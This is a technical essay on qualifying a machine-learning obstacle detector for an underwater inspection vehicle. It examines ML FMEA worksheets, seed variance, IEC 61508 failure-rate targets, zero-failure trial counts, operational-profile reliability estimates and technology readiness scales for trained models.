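The detection score is the most useful entry. In the detector's own worksheet, the same test on held-out images was given a 5 for missed ropes. A team that traces the images from their source can see that the test set has the same gap as the training set, so the test has almost no chance of finding this fault. But the template lists incomplete requests in step 1 and dependent test sets in step 10 without connecting them, and a team that scored the first row assuming the test was sound would enter a much lower number.

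Schmitt explained in Torc's 2025 webinar, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, that severity scores come from the FMEA of the whole system, since only that analysis covers what a missed rope does to the vehicle. Occurrence is harder to score. A factory that tightens thousands of bolts can count the loose ones, but the company has written only one data request for this detector, and a frequency based on one request means little.

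The entries supplied with the template also need checking. For inadequate feature engineering (a poor choice of quantities to compute from the raw data), Torc proposes documenting the transformations, which would help a team find the mistake later but wouldn't prevent it. For an unsuitable algorithm, it proposes an automated search for better settings, which may only find the best settings for the wrong algorithm. A team that accepts such rows unchanged could lower its scores without lowering the risk.

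### From a good process to a good model

In the webinar, Schmitt summed up the idea behind the method as "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model". A factory has good grounds for a similar belief, because the same steel in the same press under the same force gives nearly the same door every time, and inspectors can measure the doors. Training is less repeatable. It can produce models that do equally well by its own measure but behave differently on unfamiliar data, a problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

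In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, from the same starting parameters. They changed only the seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. On new recordings like those used in training, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On a different collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on the first set of recordings did worst.

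The familiar recordings correspond to the underwater detector's summer images, and the other collection corresponds to its winter images. The comparison is limited because Ginjala and colleagues studied speech and adapted an existing model. They expect the shared starting point to reduce the variation, so a network trained from scratch might vary more. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced but did not remove the seed's effect on the gaps between groups of speakers. Better data collection, which the ML FMEA encourages, may therefore also make training more repeatable.

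*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a similar pattern for images. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, again changing only the seed, and ran a program that tries to prove, image by image, that no slight change to the pixels would alter the answer. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At the size of pixel change where the networks differed most, the share of images with a successful proof averaged 54 per cent, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. For ten networks that looked for frost in photographs of Mars, the corresponding standard deviations were 0.198 points for accuracy and 11.8 points for successful proofs.

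Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a set accuracy, which partly explains why the accuracies are so close. But a company that accepts its detector as soon as it reaches a target score does much the same. Choosing the best of the ten networks is not a safe solution either, because on the Mars photographs, a network with many proofs on one half of the test images did not reliably have many on the other half.

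For the training step, Torc lists overfitting or underfitting, an unsuitable algorithm and poorly chosen settings as failures, but not chance differences between runs. The company could add a row for these differences and respond by training several detectors and testing each one in winter water. The average over the runs would describe the training recipe. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study on medical imaging, points out that such averages can make an estimate more stable but don't remove the uncertainty about any single model. The company installs a single model, so its test results have to come from that model. Every vehicle can carry an identical copy, but the next retraining will produce a different network, even if the company follows the same approved process.

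Schmitt's co-authors don't claim that the process is enough. Krzysztof Pennar, who helps to lead Torc's work on AI safety, said in the Torc webinar that a safety case needs evidence about how a team produced the model as well as results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The panel also said that the method does not fully solve the problem of unknown hazards or replace a hazard and risk analysis. Torc had wanted a technique that would, among other things, indicate how much rigour a team needs. When asked about this, Bodo Seifert of TÜV Rheinland said that the FMEA would not help, and that the team has to define the rigour at the level of the whole system. In a qualification, the completed worksheet therefore still doesn't supply a level of confidence.

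The process analysis is more convincing as a tool for diagnosis. Pennar described teams that respond to a failure by asking for more training data when the cause is a systematic error in the labels. If the detector misses thin ropes, for example, the company might pay for another 5,000 images when the people drawing boxes had been skipping ropes below a certain width. The worksheet gives engineers a reason to check the labels before they send out the boat for more images.

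### Trials and rival analyses

The 2025 paper presents a concept with a template and examples, and leaves demonstrating its benefits to future work. By the time of the webinar, Torc had spent several months applying the method to one of its own models. *The ML FMEA in Action*, the April 2026 follow-up, describes applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots.

These applications led to two new steps. "Step Zero" defines the problem and analyses hazards for the whole system, which the original pipeline left to other methods. The other step covers how teams construct reward signals or ground truth, the correct answers from which a model learns. The original eleven steps had no separate place for labelling, a serious omission given how many labelling errors Wille and colleagues found in underwater photographs. The follow-up also maps the worksheet to five standards, including ISO 21448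 and UL 4600. It describes the method as "proven", but its stated contributions are the new steps, the scoring criteria, the mapping and experience from several industries. These show that teams can use the method and have improved it through use, but not that it makes failures rarer.

A rival analysis starts from STPA, a method that looks for unsafe commands in control loops. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to five stages of development and applies it to a highway driving system. It treats decisions about data as control actions, so leaving tunnel entrances out of the planned scenes counts as an unsafe action, just as braking too late does. Of the 14 unsafe actions it presents, 11 arise before deployment, including collecting too little sensor data in bad weather. It also finds that the library of validation scenarios might lack complex high-speed traffic, and requires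 criteria for judging the library's coverage. These gaps in the training data and the tests are similar to the missing winter.

Kou and colleagues conclude that conventional STPA would have missed most of these hazards because it focuses on the system in operation. This is plausible, but they did not have a separate team carry out a conventional analysis. They report hazards and requirements from one case, do not count failures before and after, and leave quantitative methods to future work.

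The AI-FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) extends the analysis to the deployed system, including its tools, users and the organisation around it. In one example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current and a technician follows it, although no single component seems to have failed. A worksheet limited to the training pipeline could easily miss this.

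A direct trial of the ML FMEA would not be hard to set up. An organiser could plant known faults in a training pipeline, such as a missing season, mislabelled ropes or a test set copied from the training data, then ask one group of engineers to look for faults using the template and another to use only their usual review. The number of faults each group found would be better evidence than another worked example. But even if the template group found clearly more, the trial would not show how often the finished detector misses a rope.

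## Can a learned component be given a failure rate?

Engineers can define a failure rate for a learned component and, with enough suitable tests, put an upper bound on it. But the rate applies only to one pattern of use, and showing that it is low takes many more independent tests than the underwater detector's 20,000 images could provide.

### Safety targets and software

Qualification needs a failure rate because safety targets are often numbers. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A safety function is an action that keeps equipment in a safe state, such as stopping the inspection vehicle in front of a rope. For a function needed no more than once a year, each level limits the probability of failure per demand, meaning each time the function is needed.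 *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a presentation from the 61508 Association, gives limits from 1 in 10 for SIL 1 to 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4.

For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. According to *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, even SIL 1, the lowest level, then allows only one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours of operation. If the underwater vehicle meets a rope once every ten hours, it would meet 10,000 ropes in that time and could fail to stop for only one of them.

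The target applies to the whole function, which includes the camera, the processor, the network and the thrusters. Engineers can calculate the hardware's contribution from the failure rates of its parts. Software fails systematically, so IEC 61508 sets no failure rate for it and instead recommends development techniques, with more rigour at higher safety integrity levels. An annex describes how to evaluate existing software statistically from its operating record, but *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) calls such methods controversial for safety-related software. It also notes that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software, whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse. Engineers often regard trained networks this way, so the company cannot rely on rigorous development alone and has more reason to measure how often the network fails.

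### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI components

TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from ISO and IEC, sorts AI by technology class and usage level and lists process-level FMEA among its methods. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

A component's technology class depends on how well existing methods cover it. Engineers can develop and review a Class I component under existing safety standards. A Class II component needs additional methods to fill the gaps, and for Class III no known methods reduce the risk enough. One product can contain components from several classes. The C++ code that does a network's arithmetic can belong to Class I, while the deep learning model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

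The usage level depends on what the AI does. At level A1, the AI is part of the safety-related system and can make automated decisions. At level A2, it is part of the system but can't make automated decisions, for example when it only diagnoses faults. Levels B1 and B2 differ in the same way, but apply to AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, it is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function.

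The underwater detector is at level A1 if its output alone determines whether the vehicle stops. The company could move it to level C by using the sonar for emergency stops and the camera to steer away from ropes earlier, so that fewer emergency stops are needed. Level D would require complete separation, and existing standards would then be enough for any technology class.

This classification doesn't produce a failure rate. For Class II it calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers have to work out for their application. For Class III it offers no adequate methods at any level except D. TR 5469 accepts statistical evidence as part of the justification for Class II and III components, and it links trust in a test score to the number of test cases. But it is purely informative and sets no minimum.

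Ladkin objects to TR 5469's description of AI as an algorithm that uses a model to produce, for example, a prediction. He argues that this does not fit adaptive control, such as the neural network that helped to fly a modified NASA F-15. The underwater detector fits the description better, because it takes in images and returns bounding boxes.

A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing general standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI. In May 2024 ISO/IEC replaced the planned single document with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Engineers are to use the requirements together with existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The part with examples was still a committee draft in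 spring 2026, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* gives 11 April as the end of its comment period.

In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work in an email during the week of a committee meeting in Sydney. Kindermann mentioned managing requirements and configurations, and solid proof that a concept is valid. This suggests an emphasis on development rigour, though one email is thin evidence of what the final text will require.

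### How many clean trials a claim takes

Suppose that the detector has the same unknown probability p of failing in every trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

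(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. The table applies the exact formula to the limits for functions that equipment rarely needs.

| Level | Permitted probability of failure per demand | Clean trials needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
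| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Showing that the detector meets the company's target of one missed rope in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. Even a perfect detector would need that many, because the company can't know it is perfect. If the detector misses one rope during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further miss. The company can't retrain the network and continue the count, because the earlier trials tested a different network.

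### Video frames and an unfamiliar sea

With a camera that takes ten images a second, the company could collect 30,000 images of ropes in 50 minutes of video, but these would not be 30,000 independent trials. The vehicle covers the last 3 m to a rope in six seconds, so the images come from only 500 approaches, with 60 images each. Successive images show the same rope in the same water against the same background, so if the network misses the rope in one image, it will probably miss it in the next.

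If all 60 images from an approach succeed or fail together, the company has 500 trials instead of 30,000, and its upper limit is 0.6 per cent instead of 0.01 per cent. If the 500 approaches were all to the same 20 ropes, and the result depended only on the rope, there would be 20 trials and the limit would be 14 per cent. The images do vary somewhat, so the right figure lies between these extremes, but the company can't tell where without measuring how strongly the results are correlated.

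Counting each approach to a different rope as one trial could avoid part of the problem. But if a single vehicle meets one rope every ten hours, 30,000 trials would take about 34 years of continuous operation. A test tank or simulator would be much faster, but its ropes and water would have to resemble those at sea.

That resemblance matters because the limit applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the company somehow completes 30,000 clean and independent trials, all between May and September, while a fifth of the vehicle's encounters with ropes happen in winter. The test limits the failure probability in summer to 1 in 10,000 but puts no limit on winter. If the detector misses 2 per cent of ropes in winter, its overall failure probability could be

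0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0041

or about 1 in 245, which is 41 times the target. More summer trials would lower only the first term. Without some other evidence about winter, the company could support its target only if winter accounted for fewer than one encounter in 10,000.

The trials also need correct labels. If the people who drew the boxes overlooked a rope and the network misses it too, the company will count the failure as a success.

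### From a safety target to a miss rate per image

A system can tolerate frequent misses in single images if it combines the results from several. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) uses this to derive a network's required performance from a safety target. The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, in which a neural network checks each camera image for No Entry signs.

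Pai considers only the alert to the crew, not the automatic braking. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so a malfunctioning alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance permits a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An earlier safety study divided this allowance among the parts of the system. The target for the component that contains the network, which Pai takes from that study, is at most 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

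The component collects results from 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If every image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to i = 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting the result to 0.0002 gives p ≈ 0.124. Pai adds a margin and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. At exactly 0.1, the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.00005, a quarter of what the target allows. A demanding target for the system thus becomes a fairly modest one for the network.

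Pai also calculates how many test samples would show that the network meets the requirement. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai tolerates an error ε of 0.012, half the difference between 0.124 and 0.1, and permits a probability δ of 0.001 that the error is larger. This requires 26,393 independent samples, although Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that other methods could need fewer.

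Pai acknowledges that successive images of a sign are not independent, but argues that the formula only sets requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated images. Pai also argues that random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so a component that meets the requirements will also meet the safety target.

This doesn't work if the company checks only the miss rate per image. Suppose the underwater vehicle uses the same rule of six detections in 12 images, and one rope in 20 is grey and hangs against grey steel. The network misses these ropes in 80 per cent of images and all other ropes in 6.3 per cent. Its average miss rate is 10 per cent, as required. But the vehicle fails to confirm 98 per cent of the grey ropes. These missed ropes make up 4.9 per cent of all ropes, about 245 times Pai's target.

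Pai's requirements also include the original target of 2 in 10,000, and a test against it would expose the problem. That test takes about 15,000 encounters without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula. The rule for combining images therefore helps the company design a reliable system, but the company still has to test whole encounters. Pai does not apply the method to test data from an actual network, and the calculation leaves out false alarms, confusion with other signs and camera faults.

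### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, work in the opposite direction. They start from a trained network and estimate the probability, λ, that it will misclassify the next random input. To do this they need an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells of similar inputs and add up the results:

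λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input comes from cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network gets an input from that cell wrong. Invented figures for the underwater detector show how the sum works:

| Conditions | Share of rope encounters | Failure probability | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Murky water | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
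| Rope close to steel | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.0050 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0082 |

The rarest condition contributes the most. Real cells are far smaller than these three categories, and each covers only slight variations on a single input. Dong and colleagues measure the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels and make the cells smaller than that, so every input in a cell should have the same correct label. They estimate how often each cell occurs from the density of the collected data, then feed the network random inputs from each cell and count its mistakes.

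The method was first applied to a simple task set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input consists of two numbers. With 250 × 250 cells, λ was 0.489 per cent, compared with an ordinary test error of 1.8 per cent. Counting all cells equally would have given 0.298 per cent. The weighted figure was higher because the network made most of its mistakes where inputs were common.

Their 97.5 per cent upper bound was 0.490 per cent, which looks too close to the estimate. The bound fits their formula only if the value they list as a variance is really a standard deviation. If the value is a variance, the bound should be about 0.9 per cent.

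Images are much harder to divide into cells. One colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and the number of cells grows exponentially with that count. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers with another neural network, estimate the operational profile from those, and test only a sample of cells.

Dong and colleagues tried this version on a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle, as it followed a route through a wave tank. The vehicle used a YOLO detector to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and a docking cage. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network less sensitive to small changes, gave a lower estimated λ than ordinary training. Weighting the cells made little difference because the operational profile was fairly even.

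Adversarial training was less successful on a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs. It reduced the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make a network less reliable overall. The underwater trial shows that engineers can calculate λ for a realistic detector. Comparing λ with the failures on later missions, preferably at sea, would better test whether its value is accurate.

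The estimate also depends on seven assumptions, each of which could fail for the invented detector:

| Assumption | How it could fail under water |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates inputs with different labels, and the data reveal it | New images show that the cells were too large |
| The data represent the inputs in use | Summer images give winter too little weight |
| All inputs in a cell have the same correct label | A faint rope and empty water fall into one cell |
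| The network does better than random guessing in every cell | It consistently overlooks one type of rope |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Murkier variations are more common than clearer ones |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | Low contrast causes errors in many cells at once |
| Sampling the cells is the main source of uncertainty | The operational profile itself is badly wrong |

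The assumption about random guessing matters for cells without labelled data. In the simple task, Dong and colleagues treated the network's majority answer in such cells as correct. If the network is consistently wrong in a cell, this method records no failures there. They recognise this problem and suggest having people label the doubtful cells. For images, they sample only cells around images they have already collected, so any condition missing from the data is left out of the sum.

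Dong and colleagues doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. But their estimate covers only classification and leaves errors in position, timing and tracking for later work. The company would need to estimate those separately before it had a failure rate for the whole detector.

### Systematic failures, random inputs

Both methods assign a probability to systematic failures, a practice Khlaaf rejects for software in general. Pai accepts that a frozen network repeats its mistakes, but points out that its inputs still vary.

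Pai therefore defines the failure probability as

P(failure) = Σ I(x) × P(x), summed over all possible inputs x

where I(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs. Training fixes I(x), so all the randomness comes from P(x). Dong and colleagues define λ in essentially the same way.

Ordinary software can have such a probability too. A program that crashes every 29 February has a 1 in 1,461 chance of failing on a day chosen at random, even though the crash is predictable. For a customer who never runs it in February, the probability is zero. Khlaaf's objection therefore doesn't rule out a failure rate, but engineers cannot use the rate in all the ways they would use one for a valve.

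The failure rate changes when the pattern of use changes. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that the usual statistical model assumes a constant probability of failure on demand throughout a product's service life. Pai expects the miss probability to stay constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable. Suppose the underwater vehicle moves to a site where 20 per cent of ropes hang close to steel and only 55 per cent are in clear water. With the failure probabilities from the table above, λ rises from 0.0082 to about 0.023, even though the network has not changed.

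An average rate also doesn't show when failures happen. If a detector misses one rope in 10,000, its misses may be clustered. A detector that struggles in murky water could work for a year without a miss and then miss several ropes in one week when the water is murky. The company might accept the average rate and still want to keep the vehicle out of the water that week.

Maintenance doesn't lower a frozen network's failure rate either. In hardware calculations, engineers count the benefit of proof tests, regular checks that find hidden faults so the part can be repaired or replaced. But repeating a test on the network with the same images gives the same result, and a replacement copy has the same weaknesses.

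For the same reason, a second copy of the network doesn't provide a backup. If two valves each fail independently once in 100 demands, both fail on the same demand only once in 10,000. But two copies of the network that receive the same image always fail together, so the second adds nothing. A sonar would help more because it works differently, but the company would still have to measure how often the camera and the sonar miss the same rope, rather than multiply their miss rates.

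## Can technology readiness levels show how mature a trained model is?

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from a basic idea to a system proven in use. Assigning a level doesn't require thousands of independent trials, because the level depends on where a technology has worked, not how often it fails. For a trained model, the level is a fair summary of the kinds of test its developers have completed. It is weak evidence of how the model will behave in other settings, and two assessors may disagree about the level.

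### The NASA scale and the subsea scale

NASA researcher Stanley Sadin devised a seven-level scale in 1974, and his colleague John Mankins extended it to nine levels in 1995. Townes (2025), in *A Generalized Technology Readiness Level Scale for Measuring Technology Maturity*, describes how the scale spread to the US Department of Defense, which endorsed it in 2001, and later to the European Space Agency and university research offices. The table summarizes the nine levels, staying close to the wording in EPRI's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a version for the electricity industry. The right-hand column applies them to the underwater detector.

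| Level | Definition | What the company might have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Read research on finding objects in images |
| 2 | Concept formulated | Decided to find ropes with a camera and a network |
| 3 | Critical function proven by analysis and experiment | Trained a first network that finds ropes in stored images |
| 4 | Components validated in a laboratory | Run the camera and network together on a bench |
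| 5 | Components validated in a relevant environment | Tested both in a tank of murky water |
| 6 | Prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment | Driven the whole vehicle towards ropes in the tank |
| 7 | Prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | Driven it towards ropes at a working platform |
| 8 | Complete system qualified by tests | Passed the final version for use |
| 9 | System proven in operation | Used it for routine inspections |

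The subsea industry uses a different scale, from 0 to 7, in the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice API RP 17N. The oil company Petronas' *Technology Readiness Level (TRL) Definition* puts a concept that exists only on paper at level 0. Level 1 requires proof by analysis or early experiments, and level 2 requires tests of a physical model. Level 3 is a tested prototype, level 4 a prototype tested in the intended environment, level 5 a test as part of the larger system, level 6 installation, and level 7 a field-proven product. A "TRL 7" detector has a successful operating record on this scale but only a prototype demonstration on the other, so an offshore buyer needs to ask which scale a supplier means.

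The NASA scale doesn't specify how long a technology must operate successfully, whereas API RP 17N requires more than three years of operation with acceptable reliability for level 7. Assessors still have to use their judgement. The trade publisher Hart Energy reports that assessors thought even three years of successful operation would bring a technology for offloading at sea only to 6.4 on the subsea scale. According to the article, a drilling device with the same record would probably have received the full 7, and the difference is due to how conservative the marine business is.

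Both scales assume that a technology carries less risk once it has worked in a more realistic setting. Bakke and Haskins (2018), who surveyed how organisations use TRLs, describe a level as indicating how much technical risk is assumed to remain. According to *Annex A*, from the Canadian government's ISED, reliability "increases significantly" at level 5, when developers first test the combined parts in a simulated environment.

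The assumption is reasonable for a valve. Each more realistic setting adds stresses, such as pressure, cold, sand or corrosion, and a valve that survives them has shown it can resist them. An engineer can then compare a new site with the old one by measuring a fairly short list of quantities. If the pressure, temperature and fluids are all within the range of the earlier test, the result should hold at the new site.

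### A clean trial at one platform

Suppose the company takes the inspection vehicle to a working platform in August. Over 25 days of continuous operation, it meets 60 different ropes and stops for all of them. This is a demonstration in an operational environment, so the detector has reached level 7 on the NASA scale.

The formula for trials without a failure gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of missing a rope. For 60 trials, the limit is 4.9 per cent, or about 1 in 20. If the vehicle had met only six ropes and detected them all, the limit would be 39 per cent, but the detector would still be at level 7, because the definition of that level doesn't include a number of trials.

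The limit also applies only to the conditions of the trial. If none of the 60 ropes hung close to a steel leg, the company has learned little about a second platform where half the ropes do.

The company could treat the second platform as a new environment and lower the level until it has tested the detector there. This follows the usual rule in qualification, and DNV-RP-A203 has categories for how new a technology and its application are. But it is hard to decide when the environment has changed. The detector's results may depend on the colour of the ropes, the growth on the steel, the particles in the water or the angle of the lamps, and the company may not know which matter. If every platform counts as new, the detector never keeps a high level. If an engineer decides which platforms are similar enough to count as the same, the level depends on a judgement that the trial did not test.

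Language software shows how far a level can fall. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) rated sixteen tools for extracting facts from text by how well they handled aircraft maintenance records from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It placed all of them at level 1 or 2, including spaCy, a software library that many companies already use in finished products. The tools had received no extra training on such records, and their accuracy was very low. Some also lost marks because they were outdated or hard to install, so the levels don't measure performance alone.

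Results do carry over in some tasks. *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* (Souei, Ur Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 239 studies of AI for a treatment in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. Only 14 tested a model on patients from a different institution. In those, models that located a brain structure or chose an electrode contact kept their accuracy, while models that predicted how well a patient would respond did much worse. An obstacle detector is like the locating models in that each image has a definite right answer, but the water between the camera and the rope probably varies far more than a surgeon's recordings do. The company would have to test its detector at a second platform to find out whether it keeps its accuracy there.

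### Machine Learning TRLs

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) keeps the idea of levels but attaches a development process to them. The scale, called Machine Learning TRLs, runs from 0 to 9. A project moves up only after a gated review, in which a panel meets to decide whether the work has met the conditions for the next level. The panel changes as the project advances. At level 0 it is just the head of the research group, fellow researchers join at level 1, and software engineers join at level 3.

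The project also keeps a TRL Card, a running record of the model's data, versions, assumptions and known limits. Lavin and colleagues' sample card is for a machine vision system in neuropathology, the study of diseased nerve tissue. Their conditions for each level show how such a project would proceed.

At level 1, the team runs small experiments on sample data. Privacy rules can delay access to patient images for months, so the team may use synthetic ones. At level 2, it tests the model in simulated conditions and writes formal requirements, each with a way to check it. At level 3, the team rewrites its research code to a better standard, and reviewers raise healthcare rules on tracking data. Real, representative images first become essential at level 4, and an outside research partner may supply some of them as a further check. The team also moves from research scores to measures that matter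 to the user, such as how many false alarms appear among the system's top results.

Lavin and colleagues find that this step often exposes differences between clean research data and noisy real data. Their process therefore includes a planned return from level 4 to level 2, which they call a switchback. A pathologist who reads the card at this point can see which earlier results came from synthetic images and which from patients, information that the level number alone does not provide.

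Other switchbacks follow from a discovery or a failed review, and one leads from level 9, where the system is in use, back to level 4. When staff find ropes that the underwater detector missed in the January recordings, the company would need to return the detector to level 4, collect winter images and repeat the later reviews. On the NASA scale, a team could instead leave the detector at level 9 because it had once reached that level.

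A team can only make a switchback to a level it has completed. Lavin and colleagues note that most machine learning projects start at about level 4, with a model or method that somebody else developed. If the company had bought a ready-made detector and trained it further on its own images, it might have neither the records nor the skills to return to level 2 and change how the network works. In that case, it could only add data, which might not be enough.

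Lavin and colleagues also set a system's level at that of its lowest part. A vehicle with a level 9 camera, a level 9 sonar and a level 4 network is at level 4, so the mature hardware does not raise the score. However, the rule does not account for failures involving more than one part, such as a camera and a sonar both missing the rope beside a steel leg. For subsea equipment in general, *Subsea system readiness level assessment* proposes a second scale for how well technologies work together and a third for the complete system.

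The process handles the missing winter images better than the NASA scale does, because the card records where the data came from and a reviewer can ask about it. The reviewer still has to notice the gap and decide how many winter images would fill it. Lavin and colleagues describe their approach as proven and illustrate it with projects from physics, computer vision and medicine. These projects show that teams can work this way, but we can't tell from them whether the finished models fail less often, because they weren't compared with similar projects run another way.

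### Narrow claims and weak dimensions

A readiness level is easier to interpret if it comes with a statement of how much the model is supposed to do. In 2020, Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo assessed AI technologies for AI Watch, a European Commission monitoring programme, and plotted readiness against generality. According to the summary in *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), only narrow applications reached high readiness, and the same technology could be at the highest levels in a specialised form and still be basic research in a general one.

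The underwater detector's network would therefore have several points on such a chart at the same time. Its August trial supports level 7 for finding ropes at one platform in summer. The company might have only tests on stored images to show that it can find all four types of obstacle at any North Sea platform throughout the year, and these support level 3. It might have only an idea, at level 2, for finding any obstacle in any water.

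This way of reporting would stop a supplier from using a narrow trial to support a broad claim. But a single axis of generality is too simple for a qualification, because a detector that works at one platform all year is neither more nor less general than one that works at two platforms in summer. An operational design domain works better because it lists season, site, depth and visibility separately, so the company could state a level for each combination that matters.

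Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer (2019) dealt with a different weakness, the project with impressive experiments and poor foundations. As Vasquez and colleagues describe it, their method rates six things: the specification, the algorithm, whether the data exist, the data's format and quality, the legal right to use them, and the expert knowledge available. The overall readiness is the lowest of the ratings:

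readiness = min(specification, algorithm, data existence, data quality, data legality, expert knowledge)

Suppose the detector rates 7 for everything except the existence of data, which rates 3 because there are no winter images. Its average rating is 6.3, but its readiness is 3, the lowest rating. The minimum is a better measure for safety than the average because a good algorithm doesn't make up for missing images.

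The ratings must be comparable for the calculation to work, but the six scales have between five and nine levels. A 4 is near the top of a five-level scale and in the lower half of a nine-level one, so the lowest number may not belong to the weakest dimension. The company would have to agree on what each rating means before taking the minimum.

### Two scales called AI Readiness Level

Two groups use the name AI Readiness Level (AIRL) for different scales. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) introduced the older one, for national security. It modifies the TRL scale so that a system must meet minimum standards on five criteria. According to Vasquez and colleagues, Browne's team had interviewed defence experts, who considered the ordinary TRL an ineffective measure for AI.

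In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) describe the criteria as gates on the way to deployment. They argue that a model could reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, and that a single field demonstration may not reveal this weakness. The table applies the gates to a hypothetical version of the underwater detector that has passed its August trial.

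| Gate | What assessors want to know | What they might find |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system behaves as its users intend, within legal and ethical limits | Training treated a false report as being as bad as a missed rope |
| Justified confidence | Whether tests in varied and difficult conditions support trust in it | 60 ropes in August, none in winter |
| Governance | Who controls versions, monitors the system and can stop it | Nobody has recorded which version is on which vehicle |
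| Data readiness | Whether training and test data cover the task | There are no winter images |
| Human readiness | Whether operators know its limits and when to step in | Pilots assume that no box means no obstacle |

This detector would be at TRL 7 and fail all five gates. The data readiness gate is the most useful addition here. Browne and Bailey give the example of a drone whose vision system was trained only on summer images and would therefore rate low for winter operations.

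Vasquez and colleagues report a similar contrast in the case studies, where commercially mature systems, at TRL 9, scored as low as 1 on the new scale. But Browne and colleagues call the systems they assessed hypothetical, so the fall from 9 to 1 illustrates how the gates work and is not a measurement of products on sale.

The gate for justified confidence also leaves open the hardest decision, which is how much error to tolerate. Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions, and ask whether, for example, a 5 per cent error rate is tolerable for the task. Commanders have to decide this for each system, and they may deploy one that only partly meets a criterion if the need is urgent. The framework is valuable because it makes such a decision visible, but it does not replace the safety evidence that defence standards require.

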